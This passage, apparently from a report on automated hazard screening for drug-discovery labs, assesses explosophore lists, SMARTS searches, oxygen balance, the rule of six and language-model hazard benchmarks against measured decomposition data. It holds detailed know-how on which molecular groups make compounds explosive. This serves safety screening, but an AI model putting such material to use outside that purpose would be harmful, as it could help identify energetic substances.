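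If a molecule has no record, software can use data from the most similar molecule that does, a method called nearest-neighbour lookup. Optima Belle had to rely on a similar substitution because Clearon supplied calorimetry only for the anhydrous salt. Tests after the accident showed how much that salt differs from the hydrated one.

| Measurement | Dihydrate | Anhydrous salt |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition energy (DSC) | 1,077 J/g | 434 J/g |
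| Start of heat release (DSC) | 114 °C | 160 °C |
| First self-heating (ARC) | 82 °C | 118 °C |
| Time from first self-heating to fastest reaction | 0.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Temperature at which the fastest reaction is 24 hours away | 49 °C | 41 °C |

Apart from the water, the two solids have the same composition, so software that strips water and counterions before comparing structures would give them a similarity of exactly 1. But the dihydrate releases about two and a half times as much heat per gram, and the United Nations threshold of 500 J/g falls between the two values. A screen that used the anhydrous value for the dihydrate would have wrongly placed it below the threshold. It would also have predicted hours of warning, when the dihydrate gave about 12 minutes.

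By the measure in the last row of the table, however, the anhydrous salt is slightly less stable than the other compound. So a fixed correction, such as doubling the neighbour's energy or subtracting 40 °C from its onset temperature, would not have made the borrowed data reliable.

The data on the neighbour did include a useful qualitative warning, which carried over to the other compound much better than the numbers did. Clearon had sent Optima Belle a 1968 report on the anhydrous salt, which described decomposition starting at temperatures as low as 60–90 °C and how an explosive by-product, nitrogen trichloride, could build up in a tightly sealed system and detonate. Optima Belle's technical lead read the report and judged that a few changes to the procedure, such as a vacuum and a flow of nitrogen, would keep the by-product at a safe level, but nobody worked out how much nitrogen that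 would take.

A screen can account for this by flagging a new molecule if it has a hazardous neighbour, but not clearing it just because it has a mild one.

Fingerprints make the second mistake easy. Suppose a stable drug has 45 features, and a new derivative has the same 45 plus five more from an added azide group. Their Tanimoto coefficient is 45/50, or 0.90, which looks like a close match. Only the five new features matter for judging the explosion hazard, but the coefficient weights all features equally. In a larger molecule, the same five would change the score even less. The energy per gram would also fall, but the score does not measure energy.

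### How well language models judge hazards

A language model can give an answer for any structure, whether or not a record exists. The closest thing to a test of those answers is *MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which built a database of 83,925 compounds, about half of which the European Chemicals Agency identifies as hazardous under GHS. For each test molecule, software retrieves the most similar compounds and their known hazards, and a language model then predicts the test molecule's hazards.

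To imitate new molecules, Xu and colleagues split the compounds into five groups that had no scaffolds (core structural frameworks) in common, then tested each group against a database built from the other four. This is harder than a random split, in which a test molecule might differ from a stored one by a single methyl group.

The physical-hazard task used 7,104 compounds and scored the overlap between predicted and recorded hazard levels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without retrieval, five language models scored between 0.36 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.48 (o4-mini). Retrieving neighbours from the database raised their scores to between 0.65 and 0.71. But 3MTox, a specialised model for predicting toxicity, scored 0.70 on the same task, so the general-purpose models had no clear advantage even with retrieval.

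The score of 0.71 covers "physical hazards", which include flammability, oxidising power, corrosion of metals and gas under pressure, so it is not a 71% detection rate for explosives. Explosive and extremely flammable substances share the highest of five levels, so a model could mistake one for the other without lowering its score. The hazard labels also come from compounds that regulators already consider hazardous, so the score gives little idea of the false-alarm rate.

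Xu and colleagues then used their system to assess molecules from 28 generative models. Physical hazards were a smaller problem than health or environmental ones. They suggest that routine filters for drug-likeness remove explosive groups early, so these groups rarely appear in the models' training data. Several models with low average scores still produced individual molecules with high scores, so the results offer drug projects only limited reassurance. Nobody measured how any of these molecules decompose, so the system's predictions remain unchecked.

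The other benchmarks are further from the screen's task:

- *LABSHIELD* (2026) gives models that can interpret images 164 laboratory tasks, and tests whether they identify hazards and plan around them. On average, the models' safety performance was 32.0% lower than their accuracy on general multiple-choice questions. A model could do well by handling glassware and known chemicals sensibly, without any ability to predict decomposition.
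- *ChEmREF* (2025) compares models' advice on chemical emergencies with an official response guide. One of its six categories is fire or explosion, but the guide can supply answers only for chemicals that it covers.
- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMol*, test whether models refuse harmful requests involving 618 molecules, of which 63 are explosives and the rest are controlled drugs, chemical weapons or poisons.

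*ChEmREF* uses GPT-4o to mark the answers, but language models can be unreliable markers. In Bran and colleagues' earlier tests of ChemCrow, expert chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 without tools, but GPT-4 as the marker gave higher scores to plain GPT-4's answers, which were fluent and often wrong. *ChEmREF* reduces this risk by giving its marker the official guidance to compare with. A new molecule has no official guidance, so a second language model that checks the first one's hazard judgment may simply give high scores for a confident tone.

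Most of this testing concerns toxicity or regulated substances. Eight of MolSafeEval's 11 tasks are about toxicity. These properties are poor predictors of explosion hazard. Sodium cyanide is a deadly poison but does not decompose explosively, while benzoyl peroxide, an ingredient in acne creams, counted as potentially explosive at high strength in AstraZeneca's pressure test. A model trained to flag poisons and controlled drugs could wrongly rank sodium cyanide as the greater explosion hazard.

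None of these benchmarks tests models on new energetic structures with measured decomposition data. MolSafeEval's held-out scaffolds come closest, but they belong to known compounds that may appear in a language model's training data. A suitable test would use molecules whose DSC results were published after the model's training ended. It would include many harmless molecules and report detection and false-alarm rates separately.

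The models in the published results are also out of date. MolSafeEval tests language models ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *SafeMol*, though it appeared in September 2026, uses GPT-4o as its main general-purpose comparison. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably score higher, but none of these benchmarks includes them, so how much higher is unknown.

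For known compounds, better models could help a great deal. The CSB found the 45 °C estimates and the European registration file through an ordinary web search, and an agent that searched as widely before the first batch might have found them. It could also have asked the supplier why a compound with a decomposition temperature of 240 °C had a storage limit of only 60 °C.

For a new molecule, a wider search can find only related molecules, and the language model has to work from the structure. Its assessment is still useful if it can add warnings to the screen but not remove them. The screen should also require a specific reason, such as a particular group of atoms or a named related molecule with measured data, because other software can check whether the group is present and the data exist.

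## Checking structures for explosophores

Even when a molecule has no record, a program can search its structure for explosophores, groups of atoms that have made other molecules explosive. The search needs no sample and takes a fraction of a second, so the screen can run it on every substance on its list. It would have helped at Optima Belle, where the compound in the dryer, sodium dichloroisocyanurate, had two chlorine atoms bonded to nitrogen. The European chemical industry was already proposing nitrogen–halogen bonds as a warning sign in 1997.

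### What makes a group explosive

Most explosophores contain a weak bond between two atoms of nitrogen, oxygen or a halogen such as chlorine. The bond is weak because both atoms have unshared pairs of electrons, which repel each other. Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350 kilojoules per mole, more than twice as much as breaking one between two nitrogens or two oxygens.

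Azides, diazonium salts, azo compounds, hydrazines and tetrazoles contain nitrogen atoms bonded to each other in chains or rings. When these compounds decompose, the nitrogen atoms can break off as nitrogen gas, and forming this gas releases much of the heat.

Nitro groups, nitrates, nitroso groups, hydroxylamines, oximes and N-oxides all contain a nitrogen–oxygen bond. Nitro groups and nitrates supply oxygen that can burn some of the molecule's own carbon and hydrogen.

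Peroxides contain two oxygen atoms bonded to each other. Fairly gentle warming breaks this bond and leaves two radicals, fragments with an unpaired electron that react with neighbouring molecules. Some peroxides are useful as initiators for this reason.

Halogens bond weakly to nitrogen and oxygen, as in chloramines and perchlorates, and readily form stronger bonds with carbon or hydrogen instead. Each perchlorate group also supplies four oxygen atoms.

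Acetylenes and epoxides may contain no oxidising group. An acetylene has a triple bond between two carbons, which is much less stable than the products it can turn into. An epoxide is a ring of two carbons and an oxygen. Its bond angles are about 60°, while the usual angle for carbon is about 109°, and opening the ring releases this strain. One epoxide ring in a drug-sized molecule adds little energy per gram, so it is debatable whether epoxides belong on a list of explosophores.

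### The United Nations list

The best-known list of explosophores is Table A6.1 in the United Nations *Manual of Tests and Criteria*. It began as a 1997 proposal from the European Chemical Industry Council (CEFIC), *Additional screening procedures*, which argued that screening would need smaller samples, avoid unnecessary tests and give everyone the same benchmark. Experts from eight countries had discussed an earlier draft at a Dutch research institute. *Screening procedures for reactive chemicals* (Mak and de Jong, 2025) traces the groups in the table to an old edition of *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, whose full list is much longer and includes nearly every structure with some energy in it.

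The table has hardly changed since the 1997 proposal. The 2019 edition has the same seven rows and examples. Mak and de Jong, who treat the eighth edition as current, describe the screening procedures as largely unchanged apart from editorial corrections. Dandy Booksellers, which sells the 2025 amendment to that edition, lists a new appendix on the Koenen test among the main changes, but no change to the screening appendix. The responsible United Nations sub-committee was due to finish its two-year cycle on 1 December 2026, but Americase's *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026) suggests that the major proposals still open concerned batteries.

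The table supports an exemption in UNECE's published procedure. A substance need not go through the tests for explosives if its molecule has no chemical groups associated with explosive properties. The manual offers this as guidance, but European law makes it binding. According to REACH Online's *Additional Classification Considerations*, a substance without such groups "shall not be classified as explosive".

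The table contains only examples, but the exemption requires that a molecule have no group associated with explosive properties, listed or not. Code that checks only the seven rows will therefore exempt too many molecules. For example, Deoxo-Fluor, a reagent for adding fluorine to molecules, has a nitrogen–sulphur bond and three fluorines on the sulphur, and neither feature matches any row. Yet Tickner and colleagues report that it took 58 milliseconds in AstraZeneca's pressure test, where 100 or less counts as potentially explosive, and that it tested positive in the Koenen test.

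The exemption also covers only classification as an explosive. The manual has a separate table of groups for self-reactive substances, which can decompose dangerously without meeting the definition of an explosive. It includes epoxides, aziridines (the nitrogen version of an epoxide), sulphonyl halides, phosphites and haloanilines. The energy threshold for these substances is 300 J/g, compared with 500 J/g for explosives. Either kind of substance can burst a sealed vial, so the screen should search for both sets of groups.

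### AstraZeneca's two tables

AstraZeneca's safety group divides its list into two tables. The first contains functional groups that can make a molecule explosive by themselves. The second contains groups that do not do this alone but make a molecule more likely to be explosive if it also has a group from the first table.

| Feature | Examples in Table A6.1 | AstraZeneca's tables |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaturated carbon | acetylenes, acetylides, 1,2-dienes | acetylenes in both; butadienes and allenes only in the second |
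| Metal on carbon or nitrogen | Grignard reagents, organolithium compounds | some aryl-metal compounds and heavy-metal derivatives in the first |
| Adjacent nitrogens | azides, aliphatic azo compounds, diazonium salts, hydrazines, sulphonylhydrazides | azides, diazo and diazonium compounds, triazenes and tetrazoles in the first; hydrazides in the second |
| Adjacent oxygens | peroxides, ozonides | the same, with peracids and peroxyesters, in the first |
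| Nitrogen–oxygen | hydroxylamines, nitrates, nitro and nitroso compounds, N-oxides, 1,2-oxazoles | mostly the same in the first, with oximes but without 1,2-oxazoles |
| Halogen on nitrogen or oxygen | chloramines, fluoroamines, chlorates, perchlorates, iodosyl compounds | much the same in the first |
| Nitrogen–sulphur | none | in the first |
| Strained rings | none | epoxides in both; aziridines and azetidines only in the second |

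AstraZeneca's list would catch Deoxo-Fluor, but it doesn't mention azo compounds, which have two nitrogens in the middle of a chain. It includes "diazo substances", which strictly means compounds with two nitrogens at the end. Azo-isobutyronitrile, the initiator described earlier, took 13 milliseconds in AstraZeneca's own pressure test. A chemist would probably take the diazo entry to include azo compounds, but a program using the strict definition would miss them. Because each list has gaps, it makes sense to search for everything on either one.

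Acetylenes and epoxides appear in both tables, so a programmer also has to decide whether one of them is enough to flag a molecule. A reasonable compromise would be to calculate the energy when an epoxide is the only such group, and to treat the molecule more seriously when it also has, say, a nitro group. Some of AstraZeneca's measurements support the idea that certain combinations of groups are dangerous. All six compounds below have one nitro group on a benzene ring.

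| Compound | Group from the second table | Pressure test | Koenen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Fluoro-3-nitrotoluene | none | 4,555 ms | negative |
| 2-Chloro-5-nitrobenzoic acid | none | 5,400 ms | negative |
| 4-Methyl-3-nitrobenzonitrile | debatable | 26 ms | negative |
| 4-Nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride | sulfonyl chloride | 85 ms | negative |
| 3-Nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride | sulfonyl chloride | 44 ms | positive |
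| Glycidyl nosylate | epoxide | 32 ms | positive |

The three compounds with a clear second group all fell within the 100-millisecond limit, and the two without one were far outside it. The benzonitrile is harder to classify because AstraZeneca's second table includes nitriles next to a carbon–carbon double bond, and whether a benzene ring counts as having such a bond depends on how someone writes the search. Six compounds from a published selection are too few to measure the effect of combining groups.

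The two sulfonyl chlorides differ only in the position of the nitro group on the ring, so checking them against any list of groups gives the same result for both, even though one passed the Koenen test and the other failed.

### Turning the list into a search

A program stores a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. It also records details such as each atom's element, charge and number of neighbours, and whether the atom belongs to an aromatic ring (a ring like benzene, whose electrons spread around it). To find an explosophore, the program searches the molecule's graph for a smaller graph that represents the explosophore. Chemists usually write the smaller graph in SMARTS, a pattern language based on SMILES.

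A SMARTS pattern for azides could be:

`[NX1]~[NX2]~[NX1,NX2]`

`N` means a nitrogen outside any aromatic ring, and `X` gives its total number of connections, including those to hydrogen. `~` matches any bond, and the comma means "or". The pattern matches three nitrogens in a row. The first is bonded only to the second, the second has exactly two neighbours, and the third has one or two.

Zidovudine, an HIV drug, has five nitrogen atoms. The program tries each of them as the first atom of the pattern, which must have only one connection. Two ring nitrogens have three connections and two others have two, so these four fail. The fifth has one, so the program moves on to its neighbour, a nitrogen with two connections, and then to the next nitrogen, which also has two, one to the middle nitrogen and one to a carbon in the drug's sugar ring. All three atoms match, so the program reports an azide.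 The pattern allows the third atom to have just one connection, so it also finds the azide ion in sodium azide.

### How a pattern can fail

A search compares drawings, and chemists can draw the same substance in several ways. Each narrow pattern in this table would miss something a chemist would recognise immediately. In the last column, `[#7]` means any nitrogen, aromatic or not, and `[#17]` means any chlorine.

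| Group | Narrow pattern | What it misses | Broader pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | `[N+](=O)[O-]` | the same group drawn without charges | `[#7](~[OX1])~[OX1]` |
| Tetrazole | `c1nnn[nH]1` | losartan potassium | `c1nnnn1` |
| Hydrazine | `[NX3][NX3]` | phenylhydrazine hydrochloride, if drawn with a charged nitrogen | `[NX3,NX4][NX3,NX4]` |
| Acetylene | `C#[CH]` | metal acetylides | `C#C` |
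| Chlorine on nitrogen | `NCl` | sodium dichloroisocyanurate, if the software treats its ring as aromatic | `[#7]~[#17]` |
| Three nitrogens in a row | `N=NN` | hydroxybenzotriazole | `[#7]~[#7]~[#7]` |

Nitro and azide groups are hard to check for because no simple uncharged drawing of them obeys the normal bonding rules for nitrogen. Modern files usually show a positive and a negative charge inside the group, while older files may give nitrogen five bonds. Azides also have two common charged drawings. *Structural Cues for Chemical Hazards*, a one-page guide from the University of Pennsylvania's safety office (Penn EHRS), marks azide, perchlorate and several other groups as charged species that may not look charged in a formula. Some software redraws the five-bond versions when it reads a file, but relying on that for every variant would be unwise.

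Tautomers are forms of a substance that convert into each other, usually when a hydrogen atom moves. The hydrogen on losartan's tetrazole ring can sit on either of two kinds of nitrogen, and the narrow pattern accepts only one of them. Some tautomers also have different explosophores. For example, the azide group in 2-azidopyridine can close into a fused tetrazole ring. The outcome of AstraZeneca's procedure could therefore depend on which tautomer was drawn. If the decomposition energy is below 800 J/g, an azide leads to a limit on quantities, while any other group leads to the verdict "Not an Explosive".

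Making a salt can add or remove a hydrogen, which can stop a pattern from matching. Manufacturers sell losartan as its potassium salt, in which the tetrazole has lost its hydrogen, so a pattern that requires that hydrogen does not match. In phenylhydrazine hydrochloride, an added hydrogen gives one nitrogen four connections, so a pattern that requires three does not match.

Metals change the connections too. In an acetylide, a metal replaces the hydrogen at the end of an acetylene. A metal that binds to a nitrogen gives it an extra neighbour, so a pattern that counts the nitrogen's connections no longer matches. Databases also differ in whether they show the metal with an ordinary bond, a special one or none.

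Failures to match aromatic rings are probably the easiest to overlook. In SMARTS, a capital `N` never matches an aromatic nitrogen, which is written `n`. Hydroxybenzotriazole, the hazardous by-product of the coupling reaction described earlier, has three nitrogens in a row in an aromatic ring, so a pattern for open chains misses them. A search for `NCl` could also miss the compound from Optima Belle, because common software treats its ring as aromatic.

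Software that standardises drawings removes many of these problems. The screen should still search the original structure as well as the standardised one, since standardising may delete a metal or a counterion. An error in a pattern produces no error message, only the same empty result that a safe molecule would give. To catch such errors, developers can keep a test set of known hazards, each drawn in every common way, and rerun it whenever someone edits a pattern.

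The broader patterns also produce more false positives. A search for any two adjacent nitrogens, `[#7]~[#7]`, would find most of the nitrogen family however someone drew it, but it would also flag celecoxib, a common painkiller, because its pyrazole ring has two adjacent nitrogens. To sort out which flags deserve attention, the screen needs a rough estimate of how much energy this kind of ring contains.

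### Energy in nitrogen rings

Rings with more adjacent nitrogens generally give off more heat when they decompose, because they have more weak bonds and can form more nitrogen gas. In molecules of similar size, a tetrazole, with four nitrogens in a row, is therefore a greater concern than a pyrazole, which has two.

The position of the nitrogens matters as well as their number. Pyrazole and imidazole are isomers with three carbons and two nitrogens in the ring. The nitrogens are bonded to each other only in pyrazole, which is the less stable isomer.

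A yes-or-no search for adjacent nitrogens flags a pyrazole and a tetrazole identically. The screen could easily also record the length of the longest nitrogen chain, so that celecoxib's pyrazole gets a milder warning than losartan's tetrazole. Finding the decomposition energy in joules per gram would still require a calculation or a DSC measurement.

A structure search also does not give an onset temperature. Atoms elsewhere in the molecule can make an explosophore decompose at a lower or higher temperature without changing the search result. When a robot will heat a vial overnight, the onset temperature may matter as much as the decomposition energy.

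### Groups that nobody has listed

A handbook can include only groups that someone has made and reported. In *Explosivity*, Westwood, Londesbrough and colleagues (2016) expect this to become a bigger problem for drug research as chemists replace familiar carbon–carbon structures with more exotic bonds. AI planners that search for new molecules could reach such structures sooner. A partial remedy would be to compare each bond and its immediate surroundings with a large collection of ordinary compounds, and refer any arrangement not found there to a chemist. A molecule flagged this way may not be dangerous, but the lists would be little help in judging whether it is.

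Some hazards also develop after the structure check. Penn's guide includes diisopropyl ether, a solvent that forms peroxides in storage, among its cues for explosion hazards. The molecule has no explosophore, so a structure check on the fresh solvent would find nothing. The screen therefore also needs patterns for compounds that form peroxides, and it needs the age of the bottle.

### Drugs that fail the check

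Applied literally, the lists flag many medicines. Metronidazole, an antibiotic, has a nitro group. Minoxidil, the hair-loss treatment, is an N-oxide, and losartan contains a tetrazole. Sulfamethoxazole, another antibiotic, contains a 1,2-oxazole ring, which is in Table A6.1. AstraZeneca's tables omit that ring but would still flag the drug for its nitrogen–sulphur bond, because they include "N-Sulphur compounds".

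A list of approved drugs would be a poor way to cancel flags, because a drug that is safe as a tablet may be explosive as a pure powder. For example, manufacturers often dilute isosorbide dinitrate, an angina drug with two nitrate groups, with lactose or another inert solid so that people can handle it safely.

Still, many flagged molecules turn out not to be explosive, and Mak and de Jong attribute some of the unnecessary testing to a misreading of the United Nations rule. The rule exempts molecules that have no suspicious groups, but this does not mean that every molecule with one needs full testing. They describe a regulator who insisted on explosive tests for a molecule with 16 carbon atoms and a single nitro group, against the advice of an independent expert. They considered the compound almost certainly not explosive, and the tests cost about €12,000.

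Westwood and colleagues had a less obvious case while preparing a new cancer drug, a di-N-oxide, for early clinical trials. Routine tests had found what looked like a sharp melting point, normally a sign of purity. On review, the chemists realised that the compound was releasing up to 1,000 J/g of heat at 190 °C, whereas a melting solid would absorb heat. It took several weeks to find a laboratory that could test for explosives and also handle an active anticancer compound. The formal tests used 200–250 grams, cost more than £72,000 and showed that the drug was not explosive. By then, more than a year had passed since the discovery, and all work in the meantime had to allow for the possibility that the drug was explosive.

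To avoid such surprises, Westwood and colleagues propose a flow chart for drug designers. It has three steps:

1. Does the molecule contain a group from a short version of the United Nations list?
2. Is its oxygen balance, a measure of how much oxygen it has compared with what it needs to burn fully, below −200?
3. Does it start to decompose below 500 °C and release more than 500 J/g?

A compound goes on to formal testing if the answer at all three steps is yes, and a no at any step ends the process. The first two steps require only a structure, so designers can apply them before anyone makes the compound. The third requires a few milligrams of the compound for differential scanning calorimetry (DSC).

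The idea is sound, but the chart needs correcting before a programmer uses it. Its first step lists "dienes" where the United Nations table has "1,2-dienes", an unusual group in which two double bonds share a carbon atom. "Dienes" also covers vitamin A and many other harmless molecules with two or more ordinary double bonds.

The second step has a more serious error, because it reverses the United Nations rule. The manual exempts molecules with an oxygen balance below −200 from the tests because they are very short of oxygen, but under the chart, their assessment continues. Benzoyl peroxide has an oxygen balance of about −192, so the chart would clear it at this step, yet at 70–75% strength it failed both AstraZeneca's pressure test and the Koenen test. The mistake may be only in the drawing. But if the chemists followed the step as printed, their own drug must have had an oxygen balance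 below −200 to reach the £72,000 tests, and the United Nations rule would have exempted it from them.

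## Counting rules: oxygen balance, the rule of six and nitrogen content

The oxygen balance in that flow chart is one of several screening rules that need little more than a count of atoms. Other rules compare the number of carbon atoms with the number of explosophores, or limit the share of nitrogen. A computer can apply these rules instantly to a molecule nobody has made, and many chemists use them at the bench. They are better at flagging hazards than at ruling them out, because several ordinary reagents pass them and still explode when heated in a steel tube.

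### Oxygen balance

Oxygen balance compares the oxygen in a molecule with the amount it would need to burn completely. A molecule with x carbon, y hydrogen and z oxygen atoms needs 2x oxygen atoms to turn its carbon into carbon dioxide, and y/2 to turn its hydrogen into water. It already has z of them. Each missing atom weighs 16 g/mol, so as a percentage of the molar mass M,

oxygen balance = −1600 (2x + y/2 − z) / M.

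The result is negative if the molecule has too little oxygen and positive if it has more than it needs. TNT (C₇H₅N₃O₆, 227 g/mol) needs 14 + 2.5 = 16.5 oxygen atoms and has 6, so it is 10.5 short, and its oxygen balance is −1600 × 10.5 / 227 = −74. According to HEL Group, which makes calorimeters, most detonating explosives score above −100.

A 1949 review by Lothrop and Handrick popularized the measure by relating it to the performance of known explosives. Because they studied explosives, their results could not show how often harmless compounds have similar scores, and many do. Methanol, CH₄O, is three oxygen atoms short and scores −1600 × 3 / 32 = −150. Glucose scores −107, closer to zero than 2,4-dinitrotoluene at −114.

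HEL Group uses methanol as an example of misusing the formula, which is meant for molecules with strongly oxidising groups such as nitro or peroxide. The formula counts all oxygen the same way, but the oxygen in methanol and glucose is already bonded to carbon and hydrogen, so much of the energy from joining them has already been released. The oxygen in a nitro group can still burn part of the molecule.

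### The exemption below −200

The United Nations exemption has two conditions, and a programmer could easily miss one. The version used by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, exempts a substance from classification as an explosive if its explosophores include oxygen and its oxygen balance is below −200. REACH Online gives the same wording for European law.

The radical initiator azo-isobutyronitrile (AIBN) shows why the first condition matters. Its formula is C₈H₁₂N₄, so it needs 22 oxygen atoms and has none, which gives an oxygen balance of −1600 × 22 / 164.2 = −214. A program that checks only the oxygen balance would exempt AIBN, but it exploded in AstraZeneca's Koenen test. The azo group needs no oxygen because it releases energy by forming nitrogen gas.

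tert-Butyl peroxybenzoate, C₁₁H₁₄O₃, also scores −214. It meets both conditions, since a peroxide group is made of oxygen, yet it exploded in the Koenen test even with a vent of at least 3.5 mm. That was the worst of AstraZeneca's published Koenen results. (A wider vent lets gas escape faster, so a substance that still bursts the tube is more violent.)

This compound is still regulated despite the exemption, because organic peroxides and self-reactive substances each have their own hazard class. OSHA's procedure for self-reactive substances has no exemption based on oxygen balance.

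Critics have questioned oxygen balance as a hazard measure for decades. *The oxygen balance criterion for thermal hazards assessment* (Shanley and Melhem, 1995) evaluated it as a screening technique, and AstraZeneca's safety group cites the paper when warning that the −200 test has limitations. Most explosives contain both an oxidising part and a fuel part, so it was reasonable to look for a link between oxygen balance and hazard. But oxygen balance is little help in assessing diazo compounds, azides and nitrides, which Shanley and Melhem also list among the substances that can react violently with themselves.

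### The rule of six

The rule of six requires at least six carbon atoms, or other atoms of similar or greater size, per explosophore. Stanford University's *Information on Azide Compounds* credits it to Kolb, Finn and Sharpless's *Click Chemistry* (2001), which introduced a way of building molecules from a few dependable reactions. The University of Illinois still includes the rule in its guidance.

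The reasoning is that inert atoms dilute the energetic group. To apply the rule, a program counts the explosophores, multiplies by six and compares the result with the number of carbon atoms. The antibiotic metronidazole has six carbons and one nitro group, so it just passes. The angina drug isosorbide dinitrate also has six carbons but two nitrate groups, so it would need 12 carbons and fails.

Chemists can disagree about both numbers. The University of Pittsburgh first states the rule in terms of carbons alone, then adds that other atoms of about the same size also count. After the Optima Belle explosion, CSB applied the looser version to sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, which needs 12 atoms because it has two nitrogen–chlorine bonds. CSB counted nine (three carbons, one nitrogen and five oxygens), so the compound failed. It would also have failed if CSB had counted only the three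 carbons, or had left out the two oxygens in the water that the dryer was supposed to remove.

Hydroxybenzotriazole, the by-product of the coupling reaction, passes or fails the rule of six depending on how its explosophores are counted. It has six carbons, exactly enough to pass if its three linked nitrogens count as one explosophore. If the bond between nitrogen and oxygen counts as a second, the molecule needs 12 carbons and fails. CSB quotes a published warning that consistent counting is one of the rule's main difficulties. Software needs the counting method written down in advance.

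### Ratios and limits for azides

Azides have their own rule, which requires

(N_C + N_O) / N_N ≥ 3,

where the three terms are the numbers of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen atoms in the molecule. University guides disagree about where it came from. Stanford credits a 2005 review by Bräse and colleagues. UCSB's *Synthesizing, Purifying, and Handling Organic Azides*, a fact sheet from UC Santa Barbara, credits the click chemistry paper, but also lists a 1966 book on nitrogen compounds by P. A. S. Smith, the oldest of the three.

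The fact sheet specifies that every nitrogen counts, including those outside the azide group. This changes the result for the HIV drug zidovudine (C₁₀H₁₃N₅O₄), which narrowly fails with a ratio of (10 + 4) / 5 = 2.8. A program that counted only the three azide nitrogens would get 4.7 and pass it.

UCSB also sets storage limits, but bases them on carbon and nitrogen without the oxygen:

- **Ratio of 3 or more:** the pure azide can be stored, in amounts up to 20 grams. Nonyl azide, with nine carbons and three nitrogens, is the smallest that qualifies.
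- **Ratio between 1 and 3:** the azide can be isolated, but should be stored only as a cold, dilute solution containing less than 5 grams.
- **Ratio below 1:** nobody should isolate the azide at all.

AstraZeneca uses weight instead, putting an azide or tetrazole in its higher-risk class if what the company calls azide nitrogen makes up 5% or more of the molecule's weight. An azide group's three nitrogen atoms contribute 42 g/mol, so a molecule with one azide group falls below the limit only if its molar mass is above 840 g/mol, and few small-molecule drugs are that heavy.

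Tickner and colleagues give some support for such a strict limit. Among azides known to be potentially explosive, 2,4,6-tribromophenyl azide has the least nitrogen, at about 11%, so the limit leaves a roughly twofold safety margin. This azide passes the rule of six because it has six carbons and one azide group, and it passes more comfortably if its three bromine atoms also count.

The two azide rules can lead to very different advice. Nonyl azide is about 25% azide nitrogen, so AstraZeneca would put it in the higher-risk class and, without further testing, advise against isolating more than 100 mg. UCSB allows storage of up to 20 grams, or 200 times as much. A screen without test data should use the smaller amount.

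### Comparing the rules with Koenen results

Tickner and colleagues report Koenen results for 19 different compounds, excluding samples wetted with water. Their paper doesn't apply the counting rules to these compounds, but the rules require only the compounds' formulas. In the table below, a positive result means the tube burst with a vent of 2 mm or wider. The oxygen balances count only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. They are for the undiluted compounds, except hydroxybenzotriazole, which includes its water.

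| Compound | Carbons per explosophore | Oxygen balance | Koenen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzoyl peroxide (tested at 70–75%) | 14 | −192 | positive |
| tert-Butyl peroxybenzoate | 11 | −214 | positive |
| TBTU (a coupling reagent) | 11 | −145 | positive |
| 2-Methyl-4-nitroindole | 9 | −182 | positive |
| AIBN | 8 | −214 | positive |
| tert-Butylperoxy isopropyl carbonate (tested at 75%) | 8 | −182 | positive |
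| 4-Carboxybenzenesulfonazide | 7 | −88 | positive |
| Hydroxybenzotriazole hydrate | 6 | −141 | positive |
| Deoxo-Fluor | 6 | −123 | positive |
| 3-Nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride | 6 | −72 | positive |
| Glycidyl nosylate | 4.5 | −102 | positive |
| 5-Nitro-3-pyrazolecarboxylic acid | 4 | −56 | positive |
| 2,4-Dinitrophenylhydrazine | 2 | −89 | positive |
| 4-Methyl-3-nitrobenzonitrile | 8 | −168 | negative |
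| 4-Fluoro-3-nitrotoluene | 7 | −155 | negative |
| 2-Chloro-5-nitrobenzoic acid | 7 | −95 | negative |
| 4-Nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride | 6 | −72 | negative |
| 2,4-Dinitrotoluene | 3.5 | −114 | negative |
| Azodicarbonamide | 2 | −55 | negative |

The rule of six flags only three of the 13 compounds that tested positive, and it also flags two of the six that tested negative. 2-Methyl-4-nitroindole passes because it has nine carbons for its one nitro group, and benzoyl peroxide passes because it has 14 for its one peroxide group.

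Under stricter counting, nitrogen–oxygen and nitrogen–sulphur bonds count as extra explosophores even when they are attached to another one. The rule then also catches hydroxybenzotriazole, TBTU and the sulfonazide, bringing the total to six of the 13, with no more false alarms among the other six. If oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur count as diluting atoms, as the looser version allows, only one or two of the 13 fail, depending on whether the carbons in glycidyl nosylate's epoxide ring count. A screen that uses the rule should therefore count only carbons as diluting atoms and count every explosophore, even when they overlap.

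Oxygen balance does no better. On a scale that CSB reproduces and drug companies have used, compounds between −120 and +80 rank as high hazard and those between −240 and −120 as medium. Five of the 13 compounds that burst the tube rank as high, compared with four of the six that didn't. 2-Chloro-5-nitrobenzoic acid, at −95, ranks as high but tested negative, while the nitroindole ranks as medium and tested positive.

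The exemption below −200 does even worse on this set. Properly applied, it clears only tert-butyl peroxybenzoate, which tested positive. Dilution can also bring a mixture below −200. AstraZeneca tested tert-butylperoxy isopropyl carbonate with about 25% mineral oil, which is mostly carbon and hydrogen and has an oxygen balance near −342. The oil lowers the oxygen balance from −182 for the pure peroxide to about −222, but the mixture still burst the tube.

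The sulfonazide is the only azide in the table. Its ratio is (7 + 4) / 3 = 3.7, so it passes the azide rule, but it is 18% azide nitrogen by weight, well over AstraZeneca's limit. One compound is not enough to show which rule is better in general. Stanford warns that aromatic and carbonyl azides are much less stable than aliphatic ones, and neither rule accounts for this difference.

These results do not give a detection rate for ordinary laboratory work, because Tickner and colleagues present a selection of compounds, most of which someone already had reason to test. A negative Koenen result also does not prove that a compound is harmless. Dry 2,4-dinitrotoluene tested negative but took only 7 milliseconds in AstraZeneca's pressure test, well below the 100-millisecond hazard threshold.

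CSB also quotes a much more favourable published assessment that the rule of six reliably identifies known explosive organic compounds. Both findings can be true, because military and commercial explosives usually have several energetic groups on a small carbon frame, which makes them easy to identify with a rule based on carbon content. The reagents in AstraZeneca's table mostly have one such group on a larger frame, as do many of the molecules a drug-discovery robot would make.

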